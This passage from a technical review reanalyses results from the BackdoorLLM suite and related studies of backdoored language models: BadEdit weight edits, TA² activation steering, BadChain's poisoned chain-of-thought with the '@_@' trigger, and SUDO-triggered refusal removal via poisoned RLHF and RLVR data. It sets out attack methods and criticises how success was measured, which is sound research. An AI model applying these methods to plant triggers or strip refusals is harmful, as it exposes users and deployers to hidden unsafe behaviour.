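| No worked examples: Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.07 → 60.69 | 31.73 → 57.00 | 44.32 → 50.82 |
| Worked examples: GPT-2 | 49.65 → 98.59 | 26.94 → 100 | 35.76 → 91.12 |
| Worked examples: Llama-2-7B-Chat | 56.85 → 65.46 | 48.50 → 55.42 | 42.52 → 45.08 |
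| Worked examples: Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.02 → 71.12 | 39.52 → 65.23 | 46.12 → 52.48 |

On SST-2 without worked examples, BadEdit's ASR falls from 99.54% on GPT-2 to 88.57% on Llama-2 and 60.69% on Llama-3. Chance is about 50% here, so the Llama-3 result is much weaker than it looks. The trigger effect, the rise in ASR when the trigger is present, understates the attack's success on GPT-2. It is 40.6 points on GPT-2 and 37.6 on Llama-2, but GPT-2 had only 41 points of room above its rate without the trigger. Dividing each trigger effect by the room available gives 99% for GPT-2, 77% for Llama-2 and 24% for Llama-3. BadEdit worked worse on the Llama models by all three measures.

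Yige Li and colleagues attribute the decline to parameter count, but the steepest fall on SST-2 is between the two Llama models, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters. The order reverses when the prompt includes worked examples. Llama-3 then has a trigger effect of 23.1 points on SST-2 and 25.7 on AG News, compared with 8.6 and 6.9 for Llama-2.

The original experiments also count against an explanation based on model size alone. Yige Li and colleagues say that these experiments used GPT-2 and so might not carry over to newer models, but Yanzhou Li and colleagues also edited Llama-2 and reported an ASR on SST-2 of 97.55% at 7 billion parameters and 98.69% at 13 billion. Yanzhou Li and colleagues must have counted successes differently from the suite, since their unedited models score close to zero, where the suite's method would give about 50%. They probably tested only sentences whose true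 label was positive. Counted that way, the suite's 88.57% for Llama-2-7B becomes about 77%, so the two teams' results differ by about 20 points on models of the same family and size.

Several differences in set-up could explain this gap. The suite's Llama models had gone through chat training, while Yanzhou Li and colleagues describe theirs as pre-trained. The choice of layers may matter too. On GPT2-XL, the attack was notably weaker when Li and colleagues edited one of the first ten or last five layers. *BadEdit* recommends no layers for Llama-3, which Meta released after the paper came out. The edit is also sensitive to wording. When the testers asked GPT2-XL to call negative reviews "Bad" instead of "Negative", the ASR fell from 100% to 61.49%.

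Model size may still have some effect. Yanzhou Li and colleagues found that with 5 to 11 examples the attack did considerably better on the model with 1.5 billion parameters than on the one with 13 billion, though 15 examples were enough for both. The suite's 13 examples for SST-2 may have been slightly too few for the Llama models. That can't be the whole explanation, because AG News had 23 examples and the attack on Llama-3 still reached only 57.00%.

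The third task is listed in the suite's table as sentiment steering, but it uses CounterFact, a set of factual statements for the model to complete. The prompts ask for a person's mother tongue, and the attack succeeds when the model answers "Hungarian". Yanzhou Li and colleagues did have a sentiment task, in which the planted reply began with "I don't like" and the topic of the question, but the suite left it out. Scores on the third task therefore can't be compared with the steering scores for the five poisoning attacks, where the planted answer was an insult.

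The baselines in this column are also odd. An unedited GPT2-XL answers "Hungarian" to 0.09% of such prompts, whereas the suite's edited models have success rates of 36% to 46% without the trigger. Either the edit changed the answers to that many ordinary prompts, or the suite counted something other than the answer "Hungarian". Yige Li and colleagues don't say which, though they interpret high rates without the trigger as a sign that the attack compromises the model even then. On Llama-2 without worked examples, adding the trigger lowered the score by 5 points, so the edit doesn't seem to have planted a working backdoor there.

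### How TA² steers a model

*Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2023) leaves the model's weights unchanged and alters its hidden states, the vectors that represent each token and that every layer adds to. Answers that refuse a dangerous request produce different vectors from answers that comply. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the vectors for the two kinds of answer are mixed together at layer 7 and form separate clusters by layer 10.

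The attacker first collects pairs of answers to the same prompts. One answer in each pair is the model's own well-behaved reply, and the other is a bad reply, usually from a "teacher" model without safety training. The attacker runs both through the target model, records the activations, and averages the differences over all prompts $P$:

$$z=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\left(a_i^{+}-a_i^{-}\right),\qquad x'=x+c\,z$$

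Here $a_i^{+}$ is the activation for the well-behaved answer to prompt $i$, $a_i^{-}$ is the activation for the bad one, and $z$ is the steering vector. The attacker replaces the hidden state $x$ at one layer with $x'$ while the model runs, without training the model. The vector $z$ points from bad answers towards good ones, so a negative strength $c$ pushes the model towards bad ones. Wang and Shu compare the two sets of activations at each of the middle layers and choose the layer where they differ most.

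The strength $c$ is harder to choose. If it is too close to zero, the model answers as before, and if it is too far from zero, the text becomes incoherent. Li and colleagues tried seven values, from −3.5 to −0.5 in steps of 0.5, for each combination of model, target and prompt format. They kept the value with the highest ASR among those whose answers had a perplexity below 200, which is a loose limit because fluent prose has a far lower perplexity.

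BackdoorLLM also seems to have tested on the prompts used to build its vectors. For refusal removal, it split AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, into 400 for training and 120 for testing. But every refusal-removal score in its TA² table matches a whole number of successes out of 520 (98.46% is 512), and hardly any could come from 120. The vectors are averages over 400 prompts and can't memorize individual requests, so the overlap itself probably did little harm. But choosing the best of seven vector strengths on the same prompts used for the final score will have raised the results somewhat.

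### Is the vector a trigger?

Li and colleagues list the steering vector as the trigger, so their "without trigger" column shows results for the ordinary model and their "with trigger" column shows results for the same model with the vector applied. In the suite's tables for data poisoning and BadEdit, both columns show results for the same tampered model, on prompts without and with the trigger.

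There is a case for calling TA² a backdoor, since the attacker can turn the vector on and off at will, could serve the honest model to inspectors and the steered one to everybody else, and leaves weights that pass any check. But in the scenario Wang and Shu describe, the attacker publishes the steered model through a web service or a model-sharing site, and any prompt sets off the bad behaviour. A tester who sent a few harmful requests would notice at once. If a backdoor needs a signal in the input, TA² as both teams tested it tampers with the model but does not add a backdoor.

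PoisonBench's stealth score shows the difference, because it falls as the planted behaviour leaks into prompts without the trigger. With an always-on vector, the leak is as large as the attack's whole effect, so an attack that raises the success rate by 73 points would have a stealth score of 0.27, and a stronger one would score lower. TA² could become a real backdoor if the operator's software added the vector only when a request contained a chosen phrase, but neither team tried this.

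### TA² and the size of the model

Li and colleagues tested TA² with two kinds of prompt. A freeform prompt asks the model to fulfil the request directly. A choice prompt shows the model a good and a bad answer, labelled A and B, and asks it to pick one. The rates for refusal removal, in per cent, are as follows.

| Model | Freeform, without vector | Freeform, with vector | Choice, without vector | Choice, with vector |
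|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 24.42 | 51.15 | 24.04 | 67.50 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 28.27 | 25.38 | 25.19 | 98.46 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.27 | 67.69 | 67.69 | 94.62 |
| Vicuna-7B-V1.5 | 19.23 | 70.19 | 5.19 | 71.92 |

BackdoorLLM calls TA² "ineffective" against models of higher capacity, citing 25.38% on Llama-2-13B compared with 67.50% on Llama-2-7B and 71.92% on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model built on Llama-2. The low figure comes from freeform prompts and the two high ones from choice prompts. With choice prompts, the vector adds 43 points on Llama-2-7B and 73 on Llama-2-13B, the largest model in the table and the one with the largest gain. With freeform prompts, the attack fails on Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B but works on the two 7B models. The table therefore shows that prompt format matters a great deal, but it doesn't support a general rule about model size.

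The 98.46% is not strong evidence of danger either. The choice prompt already contains the harmful answer, so the model has much less to write. The scoring also appears to count any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, since the suite's rates for the ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat, 24.42% and 24.04%, are exactly 100 minus the refusal rates that Wang and Shu report for it. Wang and Shu warn that a steered model may stop refusing and still be of little use to an attacker. When they asked their steered model for code to write spam emails, it produced code that was plainly poor.

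The same way of counting probably explains the suite's finding that TA² does not make Llama models biased. The test uses BOLD, a collection of harmless openings of Wikipedia sentences that a model has to continue. Wang and Shu measured the sentiment of the continuations and reported refusals as a side result, while the suite's "bias" rates track the share of prompts that the model did not refuse. On Vicuna with choice prompts, for example, the suite reports 14.32% before steering and 34.55% after, and the refusal rates in Wang and Shu imply 14.20% and 35.45%. Before steering, the Llama models already continue 90% or more of the sentences, so steering had almost no room to raise the score. In Wang and Shu's study, steering cut the average sentiment score of Llama-2-7B-Chat on freeform prompts from 0.669 to 0.232, on a scale from −1 to 1, but the suite's measure cannot detect that change.

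With freeform prompts, TA² raised the rates for toxic text on all four models, from 17.29% to 82.86% on Llama-2-7B, from 27.14% to 85.86% on Llama-2-13B, from 58.14% to 77.00% on Llama-3-8B and from 45.29% to 99.14% on Vicuna. The larger Llama-2 model was no harder to steer than the smaller one. Wang and Shu tested truthfulness on models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the share of answers that were both true and informative fell by about 10 points at each size.

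Li and colleagues have better support for their complaint that no single strength works for every model and target, so the attacker has to search again each time. This makes TA² less convenient than its description as a quick attack without training suggests, though searching over seven values is not a serious obstacle.

### How BadChain corrupts the reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting gives a model a few worked examples, called demonstrations, each with a question, step-by-step reasoning and an answer. The model then imitates this reasoning on a new question. The attack in *BadChain* (2024), by Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, exploits this imitation. The attacker needs control of the prompt but no access to the training data or the weights, so they can attack models that are available only as a paid service. In the original tests, the average ASR was highest on GPT-4, at 97.0%.

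The suite includes a version for GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. For example, the question in a demonstration might be how many pens there are in 4 boxes of 25, with reasoning that ends in 4 × 25 = 100. The attacker adds the trigger `@_@` to the end of the question, inserts the step `@_@ 100 * 2.1 = 210` after the correct reasoning, and changes the answer to 210. When a user's question ends with the same trigger, the model works out the correct answer $X$, adds the same kind of step and reports $2.1X$.

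The false step differs in other tasks: it reverses the answer in StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, and moves the answer to the next letter in CSQA, which is multiple-choice. In one successful attack that Li and colleagues show, the right answer is E and the model answers F, although the question has no option F.

They report two success rates. The ASR is the share of responses that contain the false step, and the target ASR is the share whose final answer is exactly the one the attacker wanted. The table below gives their results for GSM8K in per cent. The last column is the target ASR divided by the model's accuracy without any attack.

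| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, BadChain row | ASR | Target ASR | Target ASR ÷ accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2 | 1.9 | 82.5 | 8.6 | 0.41 |
| Llama-2-13B | 34.0 | 4.0 | 81.1 | 15.8 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2-70B | 50.0 | 0.8 | 94.7 | 38.7 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.9 | 0.8 | 96.4 | 44.8 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5 | 0.9 | 99.2 | 84.4 | 0.95 |

The target ASR is almost ten times as high on Llama-3-70B as on Llama-2-7B, and Li and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. But part of the gap comes from accuracy, because a model must find the right answer before it can output 2.1 times that answer. Llama-2-7B solves only 21.2% of the problems, so its target ASR can hardly exceed that figure even if it copies the false step every time. Dividing target ASR by accuracy corrects for this limit and shrinks the gap from a factor of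 almost ten to 2.4.

The remaining difference is partly arithmetic. If a model copied the step equally often whether or not it had solved the problem, and always multiplied correctly, the target ASR would equal accuracy times ASR. That product is 87.8% for Llama-3-70B, close to the observed 84.4%, but 17.5% for Llama-2-7B, twice the observed 8.6%. The smaller model wrote out the false step in 82.5% of its responses, so it probably got the multiplication wrong or solved fewer problems once the prompt contained strange steps. The difference wouldn't matter to an attacker who only wants wrong answers, since 2.1 times a wrong number is normally wrong too. The plain ASR, which counts only the copied step, ranges from 81% to 99%, so all of these models were vulnerable by that measure.

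### What the collapsed accuracy measures

Accuracy on GSM8K falls to between 0.8% and 4.0% in the BadChain rows. Li and colleagues define this column as benign accuracy, which normally means accuracy on questions without the trigger. On that reading, the attack would ruin the model for every user and would be obvious. Such a collapse would be plausible, because all eight GSM8K demonstrations contain the trigger and the false step, so nothing in the prompt teaches the model to limit the false step to questions with the trigger.

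Judging by the StrategyQA results, however, the accuracy column almost certainly describes prompts with the trigger. Every StrategyQA answer is yes or no, and the attacker's target is the opposite of the correct answer, so any response is either correct or on target. Accuracy and target ASR must therefore add up to about 100% if they describe the same responses, but need not if they come from different sets of prompts. In the five BadChain rows, they add up to 100.0, 99.9, 100.0, 99.6 and 100.0. The collapse in accuracy on GSM8K is therefore almost certainly another measure of the attack's success.

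BackdoorLLM does not report how a model with poisoned demonstrations answers questions without the trigger, so readers cannot compute the trigger's effect for BadChain from its table. This is a serious gap for GSM8K, because the model might add the false step to every question. If so, it would just be following the examples, and the trigger would play no part. Other tasks kept some clean demonstrations (2 of 8 for MATH, 3 of 7 for CSQA and 2 of 4 for Letter), so the attack is more likely to depend on the trigger there. Li and colleagues say they poisoned more GSM8K demonstrations than the original study did, in order to show that this raises the ASR.

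### Where the size trend reverses

On StrategyQA, by contrast, the ASR falls as the Llama-2 models get larger. The false step appears in 95.0% of responses from the 7B model, 77.3% from the 13B model and 57.3% from the 70B model. The target ASR hardly changes, at 49.2%, 45.8% and 47.3%.

These target rates can be misleading in the same way as ASR on a two-class sentiment test. On a yes-or-no question, the attacker's target is just the wrong answer, which a model sometimes gives without any attack. Llama-2-7B is right 64.5% of the time, so it already gives the attacker's answer to the other 35.5% of questions. The results below subtract this error rate.

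| Model on StrategyQA | ASR | Target ASR | Wrong answers without attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 95.0 | 49.2 | 35.5 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 77.3 | 45.8 | 37.3 | 8.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 57.3 | 47.3 | 25.4 | 21.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 83.8 | 58.2 | 34.9 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 96.4 | 74.6 | 19.3 | 55.3 |

Among the Llama-2 models, the attack did the most damage to the 70B model, even though that model copied the false step least often. The 7B model wrote the step almost every time and then answered about as well as a coin toss. It seems to have copied the step without using it to reach its answer. Whether larger Llama-2 models are more vulnerable on this task depends on whether one counts copied steps or extra wrong answers.

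The 70B version of Llama-2 had a higher ASR than the 7B version on the three sets of maths problems and a lower one on the other three tasks. On CSQA, the ASR rose from 21.9% at 7B to 88.7% at 13B, then fell to 12.9% at 70B. Li and colleagues acknowledge the CSQA result as an exception. In the Llama-3 family, the larger model had the higher ASR on every task except Letter, which requires the model to join the last letters of several words. On Letter, the ASR fell from 52.9% to 22.7%.

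BackdoorLLM's success rates are also well below those in the original study. Xiang and colleagues report an average ASR of 76.6% on Llama-2 over the six tasks. BackdoorLLM's averages over the same tasks are 42% for the 7B model, 50% for 13B and 42% for 70B. Li and colleagues call the gap slight and suspect compression, but only the 70B models ran in compressed form, so compression can't explain the low scores of the 7B and 13B models. Li and colleagues' use of the full datasets may have contributed, and so may the original study's use of two styles of chain-of-thought prompt.

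## Refusal removal as the backdoor's target, 2023 to 2026

Refusal removal is the fourth target in BackdoorLLM's main data-poisoning table, alongside wrong labels, insults and apologies. The five attacks score between 79% and 96% on it across the four models, so it looks about as easy to plant as targeted refusal. These scores are harder to interpret, though, because harmful answers have no fixed wording to search for and some models comply with many harmful requests before any attack.

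### A password in the human feedback

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to plant a single trigger word that would make a model comply with any harmful request. They chose "SUDO", after the Unix command that lets a user act with an administrator's rights.

Their attacker is one of the people who rate answers for an AI company. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators write prompts, read two answers to each and mark the better one. The company trains a reward model on these choices, which is a separate model that gives every answer a score. It then trains the chat model by trial and error to produce answers that score highly. The attacker writes harmful requests, adds "SUDO" at the end and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. If $r(p,x)$ is the score for answer $x$ to prompt $p$, the poisoned reward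 model should satisfy

$$r(p,x_{\text{safe}})>r(p,x_{\text{harmful}})\quad\text{and}\quad r(p+\text{SUDO},x_{\text{harmful}})>r(p+\text{SUDO},x_{\text{safe}})$$

Rando and Tramèr simulated this attack on Anthropic's public human preference dataset. They added the trigger to a random share of the conversations and swapped their labels, then took the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 base models through every stage of training.

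The reward model was easy to corrupt. A clean 7B reward model preferred the safe answer in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. When 0.5% of the conversations (212 of them) were poisoned, this fell to 42.5% with the trigger and was 74.5% without it. With the trigger, the figure was 28.2% at 5% poison and 27.2% at 10%. More poison could hardly lower it further, because a model that reversed all its preferences on seeing "SUDO" would still prefer the safe answer in about 26% of pairs. Six other trigger strings, including a single dollar sign and a row of question marks, gave similar results.

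The chat model was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the data, or some 2,100 conversations, was poisoned, and this threshold was the same for both model sizes. In the last stage of RLHF, the attacker still controls some prompts but not the answers, so the reward model can favour a harmful answer only if the chat model happens to produce one. More poisoned prompts give the chat model more chances to do so and also make the reward model more confident in its reversed preferences.

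Rando and Tramèr also got a backdoor to work with 3% poison in two ways. Running the last training stage for two passes instead of one produced a weaker backdoor than 5% poison with a single pass. Poisoning only conversations about murder produced a backdoor that worked on that topic but carried over poorly to other kinds of harm.

They concluded that RLHF resists this attack surprisingly well, because an attacker would struggle to supply 5% of the labels. Their set-up helped the attacker by omitting quality checks on the labels and using the same prompts in both stages. It also limited the attacker, because the answers came from Anthropic's earlier models and the attacker could not choose prompts to suit the model under attack.

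### From the annotator to the uploader

BackdoorLLM has the same goal as Rando and Tramèr's work but uses a different method. Li and colleagues fine-tune a finished chat model directly on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, so the attacker chooses the answers and needs no reward model. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), a paper on training models to recognize their own backdoors, uses the trigger "SUDO" and credits Rando and Tramèr, but it also builds its poisoned data from ready-made pairs of a harmful request and a helpful answer.

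Rando and Tramèr tried supervised fine-tuning on its own, with 5% and 10% poison, and found that the trigger "SUDO" did not unlock harmful requests that were absent from the training data. In BackdoorLLM, Li and colleagues report the opposite result on requests that they held out of training. The training setups differ enough to explain this. Half of BackdoorLLM's refusal-removal examples carry the trigger, and the model has already learned to refuse before the attack begins, whereas Rando and Tramèr's models had to learn refusals and the exception to them together. BackdoorLLM's test requests also come from the same list as its training requests, AdvBench, so they may be an easier test of generalization.

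The attacker's gain also differs. Rando and Tramèr's annotator gets a secret trigger that draws harmful answers from a company's model, which they could not otherwise change. An attacker who follows BackdoorLLM trains and uploads the model, so they already have a copy that answers harmful requests. The trigger is useful to them mainly if someone else deploys the model with something the attacker lacks, such as private documents, access to tools or a large user base. Li and colleagues describe developers who unknowingly build such a model into their applications, but their tests cover only the model's text answers.

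### How it differs from targeted refusal

A targeted-refusal attack trains the model to give one apology, so the tester only has to look for that apology. Even this test can miss attacks. The LessWrong post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* describes a test that counts only one exact sentence, so it records no attack when the model refuses in other words. The tester can fix this by listing more phrases.

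With refusal removal, the tester has no such list. Each request needs its own answer, which has to be harmful as well as fluent. Li and colleagues give the same reason for the poor results of the defences they added in 2025. A defence can learn to suppress one apology, but it has no single output to suppress when the trigger leads to hundreds.

The suite's unmodified models almost never refuse harmless requests, but already comply with between 10.53% and 84.47% of harmful ones.

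### The four models

The table gives compliance rates in per cent for the unpoisoned models and the poisoned ones, which Li and colleagues trained on 400 harmful requests with the trigger and 400 without it. The two columns for the poisoned models are averages over the five attacks. The last column is the trigger effect divided by the difference between 100 and the rate without the trigger.

| Model | Untouched, no trigger | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, trigger | Trigger effect (points) | Share of room used |
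|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21.05 | 33.26 | 84.24 | 51.0 | 76% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.53 | 10.34 | 89.83 | 79.5 | 89% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.12 | 36.00 | 84.39 | 48.4 | 76% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.47 | 57.63 | 88.88 | 31.3 | 74% |

The rates with the trigger are within six points of one another, but the trigger effect is two and a half times as large on Llama-2-13B as on Mistral. Most of that difference comes from the starting points. The last column estimates how many of the requests that a poisoned model would normally refuse it answers once the trigger is there, if the trigger never makes it refuse a request it would otherwise answer. By this measure three of the models are almost equal and Llama-2-13B is somewhat more exposed. (The 33.26 for Llama-2-7B is another slip in the averages. The five rows give 33.95, which lowers the trigger effect to 50.3 points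 and leaves the last column unchanged.)

Mistral is the odd case because poisoning made it comply less often when the trigger was absent. The untouched model complied with 84% of the harmful requests, and the poisoned model without the trigger complied with 58%. The likely cause is the clean half of the training data, which consists of 400 refusals. If so, the attack gave the model some safety training for ordinary users, and the trigger restored the old behaviour. Li and colleagues don't say this, and they call poisoned Mistral already prone to jailbreaking without noting that it had become less so. They also describe the clean half as the model's "original safety responses", which can't be literally true for a model that seldom refused, so Mistral's refusals probably came from another model.

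An attacker therefore gained little on Mistral. With the trigger, the poisoned versions complied 88.88% of the time, only 4.4 points more than the untouched model without any trigger. The same difference was 63 points on Llama-2-7B, 79 on Llama-2-13B and 50 on Llama-3-8B. A Mistral trained only on the refusals, like the clean-trained copies in PoisonBench, would separate the effects better, but BackdoorLLM doesn't include one.

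Li and colleagues attribute the differences in compliance without a trigger to how rigorously each developer trained its model for safety. That may explain why Mistral differs so much from the Llama models. It is a weaker explanation for the gap between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2, which Meta trained in the same way. That gap may be partly due to chance, because the test was very small.

### How many prompts were in the test

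Li and colleagues write that they tested on 120 AdvBench requests. If so, every score should be a whole number of successes out of 120. Of the 40 scores for the poisoned models in this column, only the 87.50% for VPI on Mistral fits (105 out of 120).

The Llama-2 scores fit 99 prompts instead. On the 7B model, the year phrase from the Sleeper attack scored 82.83% (82 out of 99), and "BadMagic" scored 87.88% (87 out of 99). Eighteen of the twenty Llama-2 scores match a whole number out of 99, counting two that the table seems to give to only one decimal place. A random percentage with two decimals would match about once in a hundred tries, so chance can't explain this many matches.

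Nine of the ten Mistral scores fit even smaller sets of 47, 48 or 49. For example, 93.62% is 44 out of 47, and 89.80% is 44 out of 49. Most of the Llama-3 scores fit neither pattern. The denominators may vary because the scoring dropped some responses, but Li and colleagues don't mention any exclusions.

The baselines for the untouched Llama-2 models look even less reliable. The four values, 21.05%, 26.32%, 10.53% and 15.79%, match 4, 5, 2 and 3 out of 19, which suggests that the test had only 19 prompts. A test of 38 prompts would also fit, but only if all four counts were even. If the test had 19 prompts, the two models differed by two answers, and adding a trigger changed one answer for each model. The 95% interval for 4 out of 19 is about 9% to 43%. After poisoning, Llama-2-7B's compliance without a trigger rose from 21% to 33%, which could therefore be noise, or could be leakage of the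 planted behaviour into ordinary prompts.

For a success rate $p$ on $n$ prompts, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

or 7.0 points at $p=0.85$ and $n=99$. With 48 prompts it is about 10 points. The five attacks on Llama-2-7B succeeded on 87, 81, 82, 83 and 84 prompts. If all five had the same true success rate and the outcomes were independent, the counts would vary with a standard deviation of about 3.6 prompts. The actual figure is 2.3, so the table gives no grounds for ranking the attacks on that model. The widest gap on Llama-2-13B is between VPI, with 95 successes, and the three-trigger attack MTBA, with 83. Twelve prompts is more than the margin allows, but this is the largest of many possible comparisons and each attack had only one training run.

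A second table, in the paper's appendix, confirms that the ranking is unstable. Li and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples from 100 to 400 for three of the attacks. They don't name the model, but it is probably Llama-2-7B, because the BadNets score at 400 examples is 87.88% in both tables. At 400 examples, Sleeper scores 94.85% in the appendix and 82.83% in the main table, and VPI scores 89.47% and 81.82%. The two weakest of the five attacks in the main table thus beat BadNets in the appendix. The appendix does support the broader point that 100 poisoned examples were nearly enough, since all three attacks scored between 81% and 86% with that number.

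The appendix also extends the test to two more models, and the percentages again suggest very few prompts.

| Attack | Qwen-7B | Llama-70B | Smallest counts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 84.21 | 84.21 | 16 of 19 on both |
| Sleeper | 100.00 | 85.71 | any full set; 6 of 7 |
| VPI | 89.47 | 81.25 | 17 of 19; 13 of 16 |

Li and colleagues interpret the 100% on Qwen as evidence that triggers made of rare tokens work well outside the Llama family. With only 19 prompts, the true rate behind a perfect score could be as low as 83%, and the true rate behind 16 out of 19 could be anywhere from 62% to 94%. Their interpretation also conflicts with their explanation of the steering results, where they said the same year phrase was not distinctive enough. They don't report rates without the trigger for these two models, so the size of the trigger's effect is unknown.

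### Who decides that an answer is harmful

*JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a toolkit for scoring attempts to get past a model's refusals, found no consensus on how to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Some researchers read the answers themselves, while others ask GPT-4, using prompts that vary from paper to paper. A cheaper method counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and the suite's tests of the hidden-state attack TA² appear to use it.

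Li and colleagues name no judge for this column. In the README of the suite's code, they mention GPT-4 only for rating the quality of ordinary answers from 0 to 5. They also give the text generation settings, including a temperature of 0, at which the model always picks the likeliest next token and so gives one fixed answer per prompt.

The method or the prompts must have varied within the suite, because its baselines for the same untouched models differ widely. Llama-3-8B complied with 68.27% of the AdvBench requests in the TA² table but 34.12% in the data-poisoning table. Llama-2-13B complied with 28.27% and 10.53%, respectively, though the second number may rest on only 19 prompts. If refusal phrases were counted in the data-poisoning tests too, the list of phrases or the wording of the requests must have been different.

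Counting refusal phrases produces false successes, because a model may decline in unusual words, change the subject or produce nonsense. It also produces false refusals, because a model may apologize and then give the harmful answer. One of the suite's printed successes illustrates the first problem. Asked for a guide to cheating in exams, the poisoned model promises one and then lists understanding the material as its first step. In another printed example, the request is again about exams, but the untouched behaviour is a refusal to help with insider trading, which a phrase count would accept as a proper refusal.

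A model acting as judge can take meaning into account, so it should catch both of these. But it may mistake a confident, useless answer for a dangerous one, or a refusal that discusses the topic at length for compliance, and its verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions. Rando and Tramèr used a different judge, a reward model trained on clean data, to score the answers to 224 test prompts. They removed "SUDO" from the prompt before scoring so that only the answer could change the score. This judge agreed with the human labels in only 73% of test pairs, and it measures tone as much as usefulness. In their published samples, models with 10% poison often respond with a few words of agreement when the trigger is present and with three dots when it is absent. The first response scores as harmful and the second as harmless, although neither contains any useful help.

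Some of these errors cancel in the trigger effect. Let $h$ be the true share of harmful answers, $a$ the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly counts as harmful, and $b$ the share of harmful ones that it misses. The measured rate is

$$\text{ASR}=(1-b)\,h+a\,(1-h)=a+(1-a-b)\,h$$

and subtracting the rate without the trigger removes the first $a$:

$$\text{measured trigger effect}=(1-a-b)\,(h_{\text{trigger}}-h_{\text{no trigger}})$$

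If the untouched Llama-2-7B refused everything and its 21% came entirely from misread refusals, then $a=0.21$ and, with $b=0$, the true trigger effect would be about 65 points instead of the measured 51. So a sloppy judge that makes the same errors with and without the trigger raises the ASR without the trigger and understates the backdoor. Here, though, the errors may well differ. Training on harmful answers teaches a model to open with a promise of help, and an opening like the one about exams can be followed by a harmless answer that phrase counting scores as a success. Such errors are more likely with the trigger, and they inflate the trigger effect.

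The chance of getting a harmful answer also depends on the number of attempts. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) sampled many answers to each harmful request from safety-trained models and found that this chance rose with the number of samples. If a model complies 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. A test that takes a single answer at temperature 0 would miss this.

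### Newer models and newer training

The same group found that refusal removal also works as a target in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which has become common since BackdoorLLM. In this form of training, a program checks whether the model's final answer to a maths problem or coding task is correct, and there is no reward model. Guo and colleagues mixed 200 poisoned prompts into training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 ordinary ones. Because the trigger is a whole passage of text instead of a word, a model that hasn't been poisoned might also respond to it, so they measured this too. The table gives the rate of harmful answers to prompts with the trigger, in per cent, for training on maths.

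| Model | Untouched | Trained on clean data | Trained on poisoned mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1 | 13.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9 | 15.6 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1 | 11.2 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.0 | 10.7 | 75.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6 | 25.7 | 73.2 |

The middle column is the control that BackdoorLLM lacks, and it shows that the poison caused nearly all of the increase. Guo and colleagues give the average increase as 73%, but their table supports an increase of only 55 points, from 13.9% to 69.0% over the five models and three kinds of task. Poisoned training improved the models' maths about as much as clean training did, so an ordinary check of progress would not have exposed the attack. They measured safety without the trigger on a separate scale, so one can't compute the trigger effect from their table. On that scale, the models trained on clean and poisoned data scored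 within a point of each other.

Guo and colleagues' attack needed about a tenth as many poisoned examples as Rando and Tramèr's, which suggests that the resistance Rando and Tramèr found was partly due to their set-up. But Guo and colleagues selected their 200 prompts from a larger pool for how well they worked, whereas Rando and Tramèr mostly poisoned conversations at random, so the difference doesn't show that this training is ten times as vulnerable.

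Supervised fine-tuning has also worked on newer models. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in the LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, planted backdoors that remove refusals in six open models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.3-70B and including Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-12B. They trained on one collection of harmful requests and tested on three others. The trigger worked on all three, which is better evidence of a general backdoor than BackdoorLLM's test on requests from the training list. Most of the models showed no leakage without the trigger.

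Hughes and colleagues then ran a check that neither BackdoorLLM nor Rando and Tramèr report for this target. They added thousands of other strings from the models' vocabularies to harmful requests, one at a time, and many of these also removed refusals. On Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle of the candidates. Comparing plain prompts with triggered ones would have shown a large trigger effect for such a model but missed the wider damage, because plain prompts contain no added string. The poisoned models were also easier to jailbreak by ordinary means, and their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, changed by −7.5 to +10 points. Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy models with such obvious side effects.

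## October 2024: PoisonBench and poisoned preference data

PoisonBench, which Fu and colleagues released two months after BackdoorLLM, tests an attacker who can only tamper with some of the preference data that a developer will train on. BackdoorLLM's attacker, by contrast, writes the harmful answers and trains the model on them. PoisonBench's attacker is in a similar position to Rando and Tramèr's annotator but has milder goals. The attacker wants the model to insert a name into its answers, or to give worse answers than it could. PoisonBench runs four attacks of each kind on 22 open models from 2023 and 2024, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

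### How pairs of answers train a model

Fu and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on clean prompts and good answers. They then ran one pass of direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before this stage. For a prompt $x$ with a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$, it minimizes

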